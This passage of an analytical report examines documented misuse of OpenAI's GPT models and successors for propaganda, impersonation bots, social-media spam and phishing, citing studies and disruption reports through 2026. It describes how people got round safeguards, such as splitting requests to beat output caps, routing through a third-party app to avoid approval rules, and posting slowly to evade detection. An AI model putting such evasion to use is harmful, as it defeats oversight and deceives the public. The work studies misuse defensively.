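A cap on output length does little to stop a propagandist. Suppose the cap is 150 tokens, or roughly 100 words. A propagandist who wants a false article of 1,000 words has to make about ten requests and join the results, which is only a nuisance. One who wants 500 approving comments of 25 words each, to put under an article that a person has already written, never reaches the cap. Generating the comments also saves more labour, since one person can write an article in a morning but would struggle to write 500 distinct comments. Developers using OpenAI's service had noticed that such limits were easy to get around. The one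 who asked on the forum about the 150-token rule for summaries came away thinking that splitting a 600-token text into four requests might be acceptable.

The cap also hampered honest customers who wanted to draft articles or reports. A safeguard that does this without reducing violations is worth dropping, and only a company that could monitor its customers would have learned that the cap wasn't working.

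However, the pilot does not fully support the staff's new belief. It showed that longer output did not make participants break more rules, but these were a few customers chosen by OpenAI, presumably not including propagandists. OpenAI's suggestion that short posts "could be" the greater danger was a judgement. Its rules already reflected this concern to some extent, since it had ruled out tweet generators a year before.

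### What OpenAI left out

In March 2022, OpenAI wrote that it was "exploring opportunities" to share statistics on safety incidents that year, but it never published a count of GPT-3 abuse by type. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of the cases were medical spam, or whether any were influence operations.

OpenAI also did not disclose how many applications it turned down, how long offenders had been active before it stopped them, how much text they had generated, or how often it cut off innocent users. It gave no dates for the cases, so readers can't tell from them whether abuse grew as the model improved or as more people got access. Shevlane lists the study of how people used GPT-3 as a "missed opportunity" of the API. OpenAI held the best record of what people do with a language model, but outsiders had to rely on its summary.

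OpenAI had a commercial interest in showing that its controls worked, since four months earlier it had opened the API to anyone in a supported country on the grounds that its safeguards had improved. Even so, the summary is more credible than a company's favorable account of itself usually is, because it includes a wrong prediction and a safeguard that failed.

### The way round the service

The controls on GPT-3 restricted only people who had no alternative to it. In July 2020, EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met on Discord, set out to copy GPT-3 and publish the result. Connor Leahy, one of its three founders, had kept his copy of GPT-2 private the year before, but he now thought that researchers without money needed such a model to study because later versions might be very dangerous. InfoQ (2021) quoted a post in which he also said that such models were simple in theory, which suggests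 that others would build them anyway.

EleutherAI released GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, in March 2021, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, in June. Leahy told VentureBeat that GPT-J was probably the best open model of its type "by a pretty wide margin". GPT-J was four times the size of the full GPT-2, but GPT-3 was 29 times the size of GPT-J. EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion parameters in February 2022.

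The group lacked computing power. Google gave it free use of its chips, as it had done for the people who copied GPT-2, but could not spare enough to train a model of GPT-3's size. By December 2020 the team was ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company moving into cloud computing, offered its hardware in return for advice on what to buy, but a worldwide chip shortage delayed delivery. The models were also hard to run. Leahy said people constantly complained that they could not use even the version with 2.7 billion parameters, and he estimated that the hardware for a full GPT-3 would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

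Cameron had expected OpenAI's lead to last "a year, at best". In February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had published an open model of its size. Others had needed only months to copy the full GPT-2. Cohere, a Canadian company, and AI21 had built models comparable to GPT-3 by then, but they also sold access through an API, with similar rules. Shevlane found that in many places in AI21's terms of use, the company's own name linked to OpenAI's charter, apparently a leftover from copying.

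To produce short text cheaply, though, a wrongdoer did not need the best model. Robin worried that open models would undercut OpenAI's rules most at "the low end of the ethical scale". GPT-J's makers could not enforce any review, quota or filter on its users. A year after its release, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned it on posts from the anonymous forum 4chan and had it post there.

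## Fake news and propaganda

In 2019, OpenAI listed misleading news articles first among the misuses it feared, and they received most of the press coverage. The people with the clearest use for such articles already ran influence operations, many for governments. Two groups of researchers tried to forecast what these people would do with a language model.

### What researchers expected

*Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. The researchers had free access to the model before the public could use it. GPT-3 did best at writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate-change denial, and needed little help. It also did well at turning a headline into a story and, in a small trial, reasonably well at rewriting news articles with a new slant.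 It easily imitated the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, though the researchers could not tell how believers would respond.

For the other two jobs, a person worked with GPT-3. Together they could write credible messages aimed at particular groups, such as members of one religion, in minutes. Messages produced this way could also change people's minds. After survey respondents read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, the share who opposed sanctions on China doubled.

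CSET concluded that GPT-3 would not replace all the people in a disinformation campaign but could help them write far more. It considered such campaigns plausible but not inevitable. It called its results a low-end estimate because real propagandists would have more money and fewer scruples. It recommended targeting the fake accounts that spread the messages, since GPT-3's writing was too hard to tell from a person's.

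A later experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), supported the finding on persuasion. It compared articles by real foreign propagandists with articles by GPT-3 in a survey of Americans. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive, as measured by how many respondents agreed with the propaganda's claims. Both studies reach the second level of evidence, a demonstration by researchers. They show what GPT-3 could write, but not whether any propagandist wanted to use it.

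Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, covered language models in general. They drew on an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts convened by OpenAI, CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory. They expected cheap text to attract more propagandists, favour propaganda-for-hire firms and help foreign operators write more convincingly in languages they knew poorly. They also thought campaigns would become harder to find, because investigators often spot them by the same text pasted in many places, and a model can word every message differently.

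"Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations", published in January 2023, expressed "high confidence" that language models would be useful for influence operations, but left open exactly how. Much depended on when someone would offer a tool that propagandists without technical skill could use. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only weeks earlier.

There seems to be no published case from before 2023 of an influence operation that used GPT-2 or GPT-3. Goldstein and colleagues called their task "inherently speculative", and the fakes from real conflicts that they mentioned in their introduction were videos, such as a crude one of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. An operation could have gone unnoticed, though, because investigators look for linked accounts and repeated text, and a well-written post carries no sign that a model wrote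 it. The best-documented early case of an operation using a language model was discovered partly because its operators forgot to delete the model's notes.

### DCWeekly

In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that DCWeekly.org, which looked like an American news site, belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its operators used an off-the-shelf publishing template, invented the journalists and posted new articles constantly. They used the site to launch more than a dozen made-up stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated a story that accused Zelensky of buying luxury yachts.

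Most of the other articles were padding to make the site look real. Until 20 September 2023 the operators copied them word for word from a few sources, mainly The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and sometimes replaced the source's name with their own. From then on, articles still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories other outlets had published the same day, but a web search could no longer find the wording anywhere else.

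The operators had begun to rewrite articles with a language model, and some of its notes ended up on the site. One described the article's tone as cynical towards the US government and NATO, and another said the article favoured Republicans over Democrats, as instructed. Other leaks showed that the operators also had the model score incoming stories for importance, presumably to choose which to use.

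Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, treated the switch as a natural experiment. They had downloaded nearly every post before anyone publicly exposed the site, and they analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. The baseline excludes the two months just before the switch, when output had slumped, which makes the estimate more cautious.

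Wack and colleagues could not rule out that something else inside the operation changed at the same time. The slump makes this more plausible, since it suggests that the operators were already reorganising. The old method of copying articles needed no writers and almost no work, so the model may have helped mainly by letting the operators use sources they could not simply copy. They took many of the new stories from Fox News and used the model to translate others from Russian state media. They could now also give a mainstream report the slant they wanted.

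The subjects changed too. Software scored how closely the texts matched a topic, on a scale from 0 to 1. From June to October 2023, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, and fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for American domestic news. The increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

They also reported that the site covered a wider range of topics, but their measure of this is weaker. They used software to estimate what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of those shares. Entropy is the sum of −p log p over the topics, where p is a topic's share. It is zero for an article on a single topic and higher for one that mixes several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But this measures the mix of topics within each article, so a site with 28 articles,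 each on a different topic, would score zero.

To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. They asked 880 American adults how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Both sets increased readers' agreement with the claims. The earlier, copied articles did so slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The model had therefore helped the operators publish more without making the articles noticeably worse, but it had not made them more persuasive. The survey could not measure how many people chose to read DCWeekly's filler articles.

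Wack and colleagues identified the model as GPT-3 because one article from the first day of the switch included a sentence attributing the article to OpenAI's GPT-3. This is weak evidence of the exact version, because language models often misidentify themselves and, by September 2023, OpenAI was also selling GPT-3's successors, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The leaked notes read like a chat assistant's replies, which would fit GPT-3.5 better. If the article's sentence about GPT-3 was accurate, DCWeekly is a real case of GPT-3 being misused, more than four years after OpenAI first warned of misleading news articles.

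The yacht story did the most visible damage, but Wack and colleagues did not attribute the invented stories to the model. They described these stories as carefully crafted and thought the rewritten news served mainly as a backdrop for them. Soon after the exposure, the operators set up similar sites that posed as newspapers of other American cities.

### OpenAI's first cases

In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had stopped five influence operations in three months. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel:

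- Bad Grammar, a Russian operation that nobody had reported before, wrote short political comments for Telegram, a messaging app, and debugged the code of a program that posted there.
- Doppelganger, also Russian, wrote comments in five European languages, and translated and edited articles for its websites.
- Spamouflage, from China, wrote posts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean.
- The International Union of Virtual Media, from Iran, wrote and translated long articles for its website.
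- STOIC, an Israeli company, wrote articles and comments for several social networks.

OpenAI did not say which of its models the operations used, but ChatGPT ran on successors of GPT-3 by then, so these cases are evidence about the successors. All five operations produced more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have managed alone, but they also kept posting material that people had written or copied. Some used the models to reply to their own posts so the posts would look popular. Some published the model's refusals by mistake.

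OpenAI rated the reach of the five operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, and none scored above 2. Ben Nimmo, now OpenAI's principal investigator of such operations, devised the scale for the Brookings Institution before he joined the company. At 1, an operation stays on one platform and no real community picks it up. At 2, it is on several platforms but has little audience beyond its own accounts. At 3, there are signs that real audiences have taken it up. At 4, news media carry its claims, and at 5, prominent people repeat them. At 6, it leads to a change of policy, some other concrete action or a call for violence.

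Nimmo thought the main difficulty was still getting text in front of readers. But he warned in Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (2024) that an operation can suddenly find an audience after failing for a long time.

### The elections of 2024

Many people expected the 2024 elections to be the real test. According to *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, the World Economic Forum that year ranked manipulated and false information, amplified by AI, as the greatest short-term threat to the world. Straight Arrow's *OpenAI: Cyber actors exploiting ChatGPT to influence elections* reported that the US Department of Homeland Security expected Russia, Iran and China to try to use AI to influence the presidential election.

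AI-made falsehoods circulated, but they were a small part of the total. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics had accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined WIRED's database of AI use in elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and argued that people could have made fakes similar to the rest cheaply without AI.

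Interviews in Taiwan and India suggest the same, although they were not specifically about those elections. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a separate work from the DCWeekly study of the same title, concluded that deception was not the main reason people used AI in propaganda. Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and often made their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations.

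These findings cover pictures, sound and video better than text. A fact-checker can often recognise a fake recording of a candidate, but has no reliable way to tell whether a model wrote a misleading post. So Meta's 1% figure may leave out much of what OpenAI warned about in 2019. None of these sources measured whether AI changed anyone's vote.

### From comments to front organisations

OpenAI continued to report new cases, and by October 2026 it had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. Its reach ratings for some of the recent ones vary widely:

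| Reported | Operation and apparent origin | Main use of ChatGPT | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon, China | Comments and images against American data centres | 2 |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs, China | Social media comments | 1 |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute, Russia | Posts promoting a fake research institute | Low end of 3 |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark, Russia | Internal reports, with some forged documents | 5 |
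| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines, Iran | Polishing articles and pitching them to editors | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

Operations that mainly posted comments did badly. OpenAI's June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes one group of accounts that claimed AI data centres were raising electricity bills for ordinary families. Another group was connected to a network that falsely claimed someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. Most of the second group's posts that OpenAI found got little or no response. OpenAI has an interest in the debate because it has been raising money to build data centres in the US, but as CyberScoop pointed out, it did not claim that foreign propaganda was behind American opposition to them.

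OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) that it had traced social media posts to people in Russia who were promoting the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. One article on migration was attributed to an Australian professor of food science.

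ChatGPT had written none of the articles that OpenAI examined on the website. It wrote the posts that linked to them, and most of those posts drew few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Outside reporting supported the main charge. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that researchers said the institute had falsely claimed ties to them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the institute angrily disputed press coverage but did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners.

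The October cases went furthest. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian group that ran a "Social Research Center" in Latin America through an invented woman, Mia Clark. The center's employees did real research and, according to OpenAI, did not know they worked for Russians. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that the operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the group's false claims spread widely enough for fact-checkers and officials to respond.

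In one episode the operators claimed to have sent schools in Lima, Peru, an email that appeared to come from the education authority. It told them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Stories about it appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some quoted a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI gave the operation a 5, its highest rating so far. But according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their boss, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create material for the campaign. The rating therefore reflects how far the whole operation spread and is weak evidence of how much the model contributed.

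The Iranian operation is closer to what OpenAI feared in 2019. Its operators used ChatGPT to improve long English articles about the conflict between the US and Iran and to write to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 of their articles on about a dozen sites, one of which had nearly two million followers on Facebook. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who also worked on the DCWeekly study, thought ChatGPT had helped them write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Goldstein and colleagues had predicted that kind of help in 2023. But the operators appear to have started from articles they already had, and they relied on editors to reach an audience.

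### How common it is, and how much harm it does

Propagandists now use language models routinely. Chinese operators have used ChatGPT to write performance reviews of their propaganda work for their bosses, KPBS (2025) reported. The forecast about hired propagandists also looks right. STOIC was a company, OpenAI thought a commercial firm probably produced the Iranian articles, and an investigator at Alethea, which detects disinformation, told Axios (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025) that AI had let many more firms offer such services. For later models, the evidence of misuse has reached the fourth level, common use. For GPT-3 it probably reached the third level, if DCWeekly really used it, and for GPT-2 it never went beyond demonstrations.

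Nobody in these investigations traced a vote, a policy or a widespread false belief to text that a model had written. The best evidence against a large effect comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which describes a Russian content farm called Rybar. Rybar's operators generated batches of posts and published them from different accounts. Some posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the account probably mattered more than the use of AI.

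Small audiences also put a rough upper limit on how many people propaganda can persuade. In October 2025 OpenAI described a Russian operation that had returned after an earlier ban and was making videos with an AI newsreader. Its 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total. If every view came from a different person and one viewer in a hundred came away with a false belief, the videos would have misled about 2,550 people. The survey experiments found much larger effects per reader, but they paid people to read.

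But these figures come from a limited sample. OpenAI can study only the operations it catches using its own services, and careful operators are harder to catch. Operators can also switch models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the same Russian operation used ChatGPT to write instructions for video generators that apparently belonged to other companies. OpenAI cannot see how people use open models. Fewer people are now looking for foreign operations, because the Trump administration has cut the offices at the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA that exchanged information about them with companies.

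Follower counts and likes are poor measures of influence. One account in the operation OpenAI calls Vague Focus had 17,000 followers, but it had been inactive for almost ten years before it returned under a new name, so the operators had probably taken it over. Operators' own claims are also unreliable, because they want to impress their superiors. The Russian operators in Latin America took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

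Good figures on reach would not settle the question either. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people who published almost 1,000 items a week at their peak in 2016. They reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, and researchers still argue about what difference it made. Because the effect of such a large operation is still disputed, the lack of proven harm from much smaller ones is weak evidence that they did none. Still, an operation that almost nobody saw probably changed few minds.

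A forged letter can frighten a dissident even if nobody else reads it, so propaganda meant to intimidate can work without a large audience. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had used ChatGPT to edit status reports on a campaign against critics at home and abroad. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, forged documents and attempts to intimidate dissidents by posing as American officials. The user had also asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Later status reports suggested that the operation went ahead without ChatGPT, and that staff in the wider effort ran AI models locally, especially Chinese ones.

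## Impersonation and automated posting on social media

OpenAI's second and third warnings about GPT-2, on impersonation and on automated abusive or faked posts, both describe accounts that mislead people about who is writing. Someone posing as a particular person, such as a minister or somebody's boss, has to sound like that person and reach people who trust them, while someone inventing thousands of strangers needs a lot of passable text and many accounts that the platform doesn't close.

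### Posing as a particular person

People were using GPT-2 to imitate individuals on Twitter by 2020. Fagni, Falchi and colleagues (2020), in *TweepFake*, collected tweets from 23 automated accounts that copied the style of 17 real people. They found the accounts by searching Twitter, the web and GitHub for terms such as "GPT-2", and kept only those whose profiles or published code mentioned automatic text generation. The dataset contains 25,572 tweets, half from the automated accounts and half from the people they imitated.

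Ten of the 23 accounts used GPT-2, which generated 3,711 of the tweets, or 29% of the machine-written half. Most of the others used older methods. The simplest was a Markov chain, which picks each word according to how often it followed the previous one in the source text.

The owners had disclosed what they were doing, so there is no sign that they meant harm, and nobody measured whether they caused any. Fagni and colleagues wrote that there was "still no misuse episode" involving machine-written social media posts, but their search could not have found a concealed impostor. The collection is good evidence that hobbyists could do this with GPT-2, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether criminals did.

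The study also showed that GPT-2's tweets were harder to tell from human ones than those of earlier models. The best of the 13 detectors the team tested labelled about 90% of tweets correctly, but all of them had trouble with GPT-2's tweets, and so did the researchers when they checked some by hand.

GPT-3 could imitate a well-known writer at greater length. In an experiment, a research team fine-tuned it on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, put ten questions to both Dennett and the model, and asked 425 people to pick his answer out of five. The 25 experts on his work were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Ordinary participants did little better than guess. There seems to be no published case of anyone maliciously using GPT-2 or GPT-3 to pose as a particular person.

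Writing well was probably never the hard part of impersonating someone. A fake message from a minister convinces people because it comes from the minister's account or in the minister's voice, and it is often short enough for the impostor to write unaided. By 2020, as Fagni and colleagues noted, software could already copy a voice from five seconds of audio. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. In 2025 somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, in messages to foreign ministers. A language model may have helped with the written messages, but the phone call needed only a short script and a copied voice. Impostors have also used cloned voices to get money, but those cases belong under fraud.

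### A stranger on Reddit

Around the start of October 2020, an account called thegentlemetre spent more than a week answering questions on AskReddit, a Reddit forum with over 30 million members. According to The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020), the account posted about once a minute, which made the writer Philip Winston suspicious. He thought the posts read like GPT-3 output and said so on a forum about the model. Another user noticed that they were structured like the output of Philosopher AI, a GPT-3 application that answers questions. The operator had left the label "Phil. AI:" twice in one post about why the fictional monster Cthulhu is so frightening.

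The user told Murat Ayfer, the maker of Philosopher AI. Ayfer confirmed that the text came from his application, said that its bot detection seemed to be broken, and fixed it. The account then stopped posting. Posting once a minute for a week would have produced about 10,000 posts, but The Next Web counted only hundreds still on the site. The bot probably posted in bursts, unless moderators had deleted most of its posts.

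Many of the bot's posts were harmless, including the most popular at the time, a story about people living in elevator shafts. Others promoted conspiracy theories. When somebody asked formerly suicidal people for advice, the bot replied that its parents and teachers had kept it alive, and the reply got 157 upvotes and some heartfelt answers. Cuthbertson (2020) reported in *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* that other posts got hundreds of upvotes.

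Nobody has established what the operator wanted. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures and abuses, lists the operator as unknown and Reddit's users as the people harmed, but no one measured the harm. The advice about suicide was fairly kind, but the people who replied to it were confiding in an automated account that they took for a person.

OpenAI refused to approve programs that posted on social media, but the episode showed a way around that rule. Ayfer suspected that the bot was automatically taking text from his application. If so, its operator didn't need an OpenAI account, and a stranger on a forum caught the abuse before OpenAI did.

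### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher published a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, EleutherAI's open model, on more than three million discussion threads from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, where racist and antisemitic posts are routine. He then used the model to run bots that posted on the board as if they were people. The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, reported that the bots wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours. Users were confused at first, but the number of posts soon led them to conclude that they were dealing with a bot.

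Kilcher called it a "prank". He said that people on /pol/ expected bots and foul language, and that the only effect was that they wondered why somebody from the Seychelles was in every thread. When critics objected, he asked them for one concrete instance of harm, or even a likely harm that GPT-2 or GPT-J could not have caused.

Many AI researchers thought this missed the point. The Gradient compared it to publishing a malware toolkit and then defending it days later because nobody had yet shown any damage. Kilcher had also put the model on Hugging Face's model-sharing site, where people downloaded it more than 1,400 times before the company disabled access. Copies stayed available elsewhere. Fortune (2022) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would probably have tried to discourage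 it.

On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated an open letter condemning the deployment. Hundreds of people signed it, including Miles Brundage, by then OpenAI's head of policy research. The signatories accepted that there might be good reasons to train a model on hate speech, such as detecting it. They objected to Kilcher posting the model's output on a forum without saying that a machine had written it.

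Neither side measured the bots' effects. The critics could not name a victim, and although Kilcher kept logs of how 4chan's users replied, he didn't show that they were unaffected. His argument about marginal risk is fairly strong for /pol/ itself, since the bots were adding hate speech to a place already full of it. It is weaker for the published model, which other people could use against other targets. Kilcher replied that he had not released the bots' code, that most sites require a login, which would have prevented his method of posting, and that even 4chan had blocked him. He seems right that the difficulty lay in posting, because a model as good as GPT-J could write any amount of abuse but somebody still had to get it onto a site whose owners wanted it removed.

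The Gradient recorded abuse of only one person, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a safety researcher who had led the criticism. During the dispute she received transphobic and other hateful messages, apparently from people rather than bots. Kilcher condemned the messages.

### The fox8 network

Neither the Reddit bot nor GPT-4chan clearly involved anyone out for gain. The first well-documented network run for gain appeared within five months of ChatGPT's release. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found it because its operators had failed to filter out ChatGPT's refusals. The bots posted these refusals unedited, and they often began with the stock phrase "as an AI language model".

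The researchers, both at Indiana University, searched Twitter for the phrase from October 2022 to 23 April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked a sample of 100 accounts by hand, and 76 probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT. But some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious websites. One of these, fox8.news, had a name close to that of a real news outlet, fox8.com. The researchers then collected every account that linked to any of the three sites, which produced a network of 1,140 accounts.

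The accounts were built to look like people. Many posted selfies copied from Instagram and other sites, and most accounts were more than seven years old, which may mean that someone had bought them or taken them over. They followed each other heavily and were about 12 times as likely to reply to one another as accounts in a comparison group. They mainly promoted cryptocurrency and the three websites.

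The fox8 network had posted roughly 170,000 tweets, about 150 per account, though more than a third were reposts or quotations of other people's tweets and some may have been older than ChatGPT. The accounts had few followers, 74 on average, and about 14 of those were other bots in the network. Yang and Menczer did not identify the operators or trace any losses to them. But promoting suspicious financial sites through fake people is hard to explain innocently, so fox8 reaches the third level of evidence, use by a real wrongdoer. It also closely matches OpenAI's warning about faked content on social media, though it came four years later and used a different model.

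The best detectors of machine-written text could not reliably tell the fox8 network's accounts from human ones. Only the refusals and the shared links revealed the network, so fox8 is evidence only about careless operators.

### The Zurich experiment

An experiment on Reddit showed that a more careful operator could go unnoticed for months. The forum r/changemyview has 3.8 million members. People post opinions there for others to challenge, and anyone who changes their mind gives the commenter who persuaded them a symbol called a delta. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post comments written by language models. According to Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the researchers read the comments before posting them, to keep out harmful content.

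The Decoder reported that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. PC Gamer and other outlets reported the finding that the comments were three to six times as persuasive as those of human users. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that some accounts posed as invented people, including a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

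According to Ho (2025), the moderators learned of the experiment only because the researchers wrote to tell them, as the study had planned. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and prepared legal demands. The university warned the lead researcher but stood by its approval of the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university also promised an investigation, and the researchers decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion with data from the same forum without experimenting on anyone who had not consented.

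This case differs from the earlier ones because the researchers did not intend to hurt anybody and they measured an effect. But a delta only means that someone who came to the forum willing to be persuaded reported being persuaded. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the quality of the writing. A person who claims to have survived an assault has an authority in an argument about assault that a machine lacks, and a human liar could claim that authority just as easily.

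The Zurich accounts went unnoticed in large part because they posted slowly. Together they posted about 15 comments a day, less than one each, while Kilcher's bots posted 15,000 in a day. Most automated accounts that have been discovered were found because of their speed or because of text their operators forgot to delete. Anyone can avoid both problems by posting at a human rate and reading the output first, but this takes most of the labour that the machine was supposed to save.

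### How much of social media is machine-written

Counting known cases therefore underestimates the total. The alternative is to run a detector over many posts. Two companies that sell detectors did this in 2026, using posts that people saw while browsing with the companies' software installed.

Spero (2026), in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, reported results from Pangram Labs for 1,002,627 posts scanned since late April. The detector flagged 13.8% as written by AI. Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, gave GPTZero's figure for July to October as 18%, with large differences between sites:

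| Site | Share of posts that GPTZero flagged as AI |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42% |
| Facebook | 25% |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 13% |
| Reddit | about 5% |
| YouTube | about 5% |

The figures for single sites are more useful than the totals, which depend on where the companies' customers spend their time. LinkedIn supplied a third of the posts in Pangram's data and 62% of those it flagged. The two companies roughly agree on X and Reddit, where Pangram found 10% and 4.4%. The AI-written share of LinkedIn posts rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July, according to GPTZero data reported in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026).

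False alarms can't account for totals this large. Pangram Labs' *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives the company's own estimate that its detector wrongly flags 0.01% of human-written questions and answers on social media. At that rate, fewer than 100 of the some 138,000 flags among the million posts would be wrong. If the true rate were 1%, a hundred times higher, about 8,600 flags would be wrong, or 6% of them. A 1% error rate would matter more for replies on Reddit. Pangram judged 98.1% of those to be human, and about half of the rest would be mistakes. Any AI text that the detector misses makes the estimates too low.

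Academic estimates for Reddit are lower and cover an earlier period. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) studied 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. It excluded texts shorter than 250 tokens, which left about a quarter of the comments, and counted a text as machine-written only if the detector's confidence was at least 99%. Machine-written text was marginal overall, with peaks of up to 9% in some communities in some months. In the politics forum, presumably a target for propaganda, it never exceeded 1.28% of comments. A small share of users often produced most of the machine-written text, and readers upvoted it about as much as human writing.

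*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that machine-written comments had grown no faster in communities where people seek information than in others. That fits Pangram's finding about replies, but comparing communities can't reveal a rise that affected all of them equally.

Detectors analyze the wording of a post and can't tell whether the account holder is real, so these figures don't show how many accounts are fake. On LinkedIn, where machine text is most common, people use their own names and employers, and the site offers a button for AI help with their writing. A manager who has a model write a post about leadership is using it as a writing assistant, which OpenAI listed among the good uses in 2019. Some of the flagged posts come from invented people, but nobody knows how many.

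The surveys also leave out much of what fake personas post. Pangram scans only items longer than 50 words because short texts give a detector too little information. The standard limit for a tweet when the fox8 network was active was 280 characters, or about 50 words, so a survey like Pangram's would have missed nearly all of the network's posts.

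## Spam, phishing and fraud

By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing but had found nobody building a tool for either. Solaiman and colleagues called spam and phishing "high-volume/low-yield operations", in which a criminal sends many messages and profits from the few people who respond. Such messages already cost almost nothing to send, so a language model would matter mainly if it got more people to respond.

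### The Singapore test

In 2021 a team at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tested whether GPT-3 could write phishing emails. The team attacks organisations with their permission to find weaknesses, and normally writes these emails itself. *Turing in a Box* (Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2021), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes how the team handed most of that work to two commercial AI services.

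The first service, Humantic AI, is a product for salespeople and recruiters. The team gave it a target's LinkedIn and Twitter profiles and blog posts, and it returned an estimate of the target's personality and advice on how to address them, such as being formal and objective. The team's software turned this into a paragraph of plain instructions, from which a version of GPT-3 wrote the email. The first drafts were "impressive but unreliable", so people selected and edited them.

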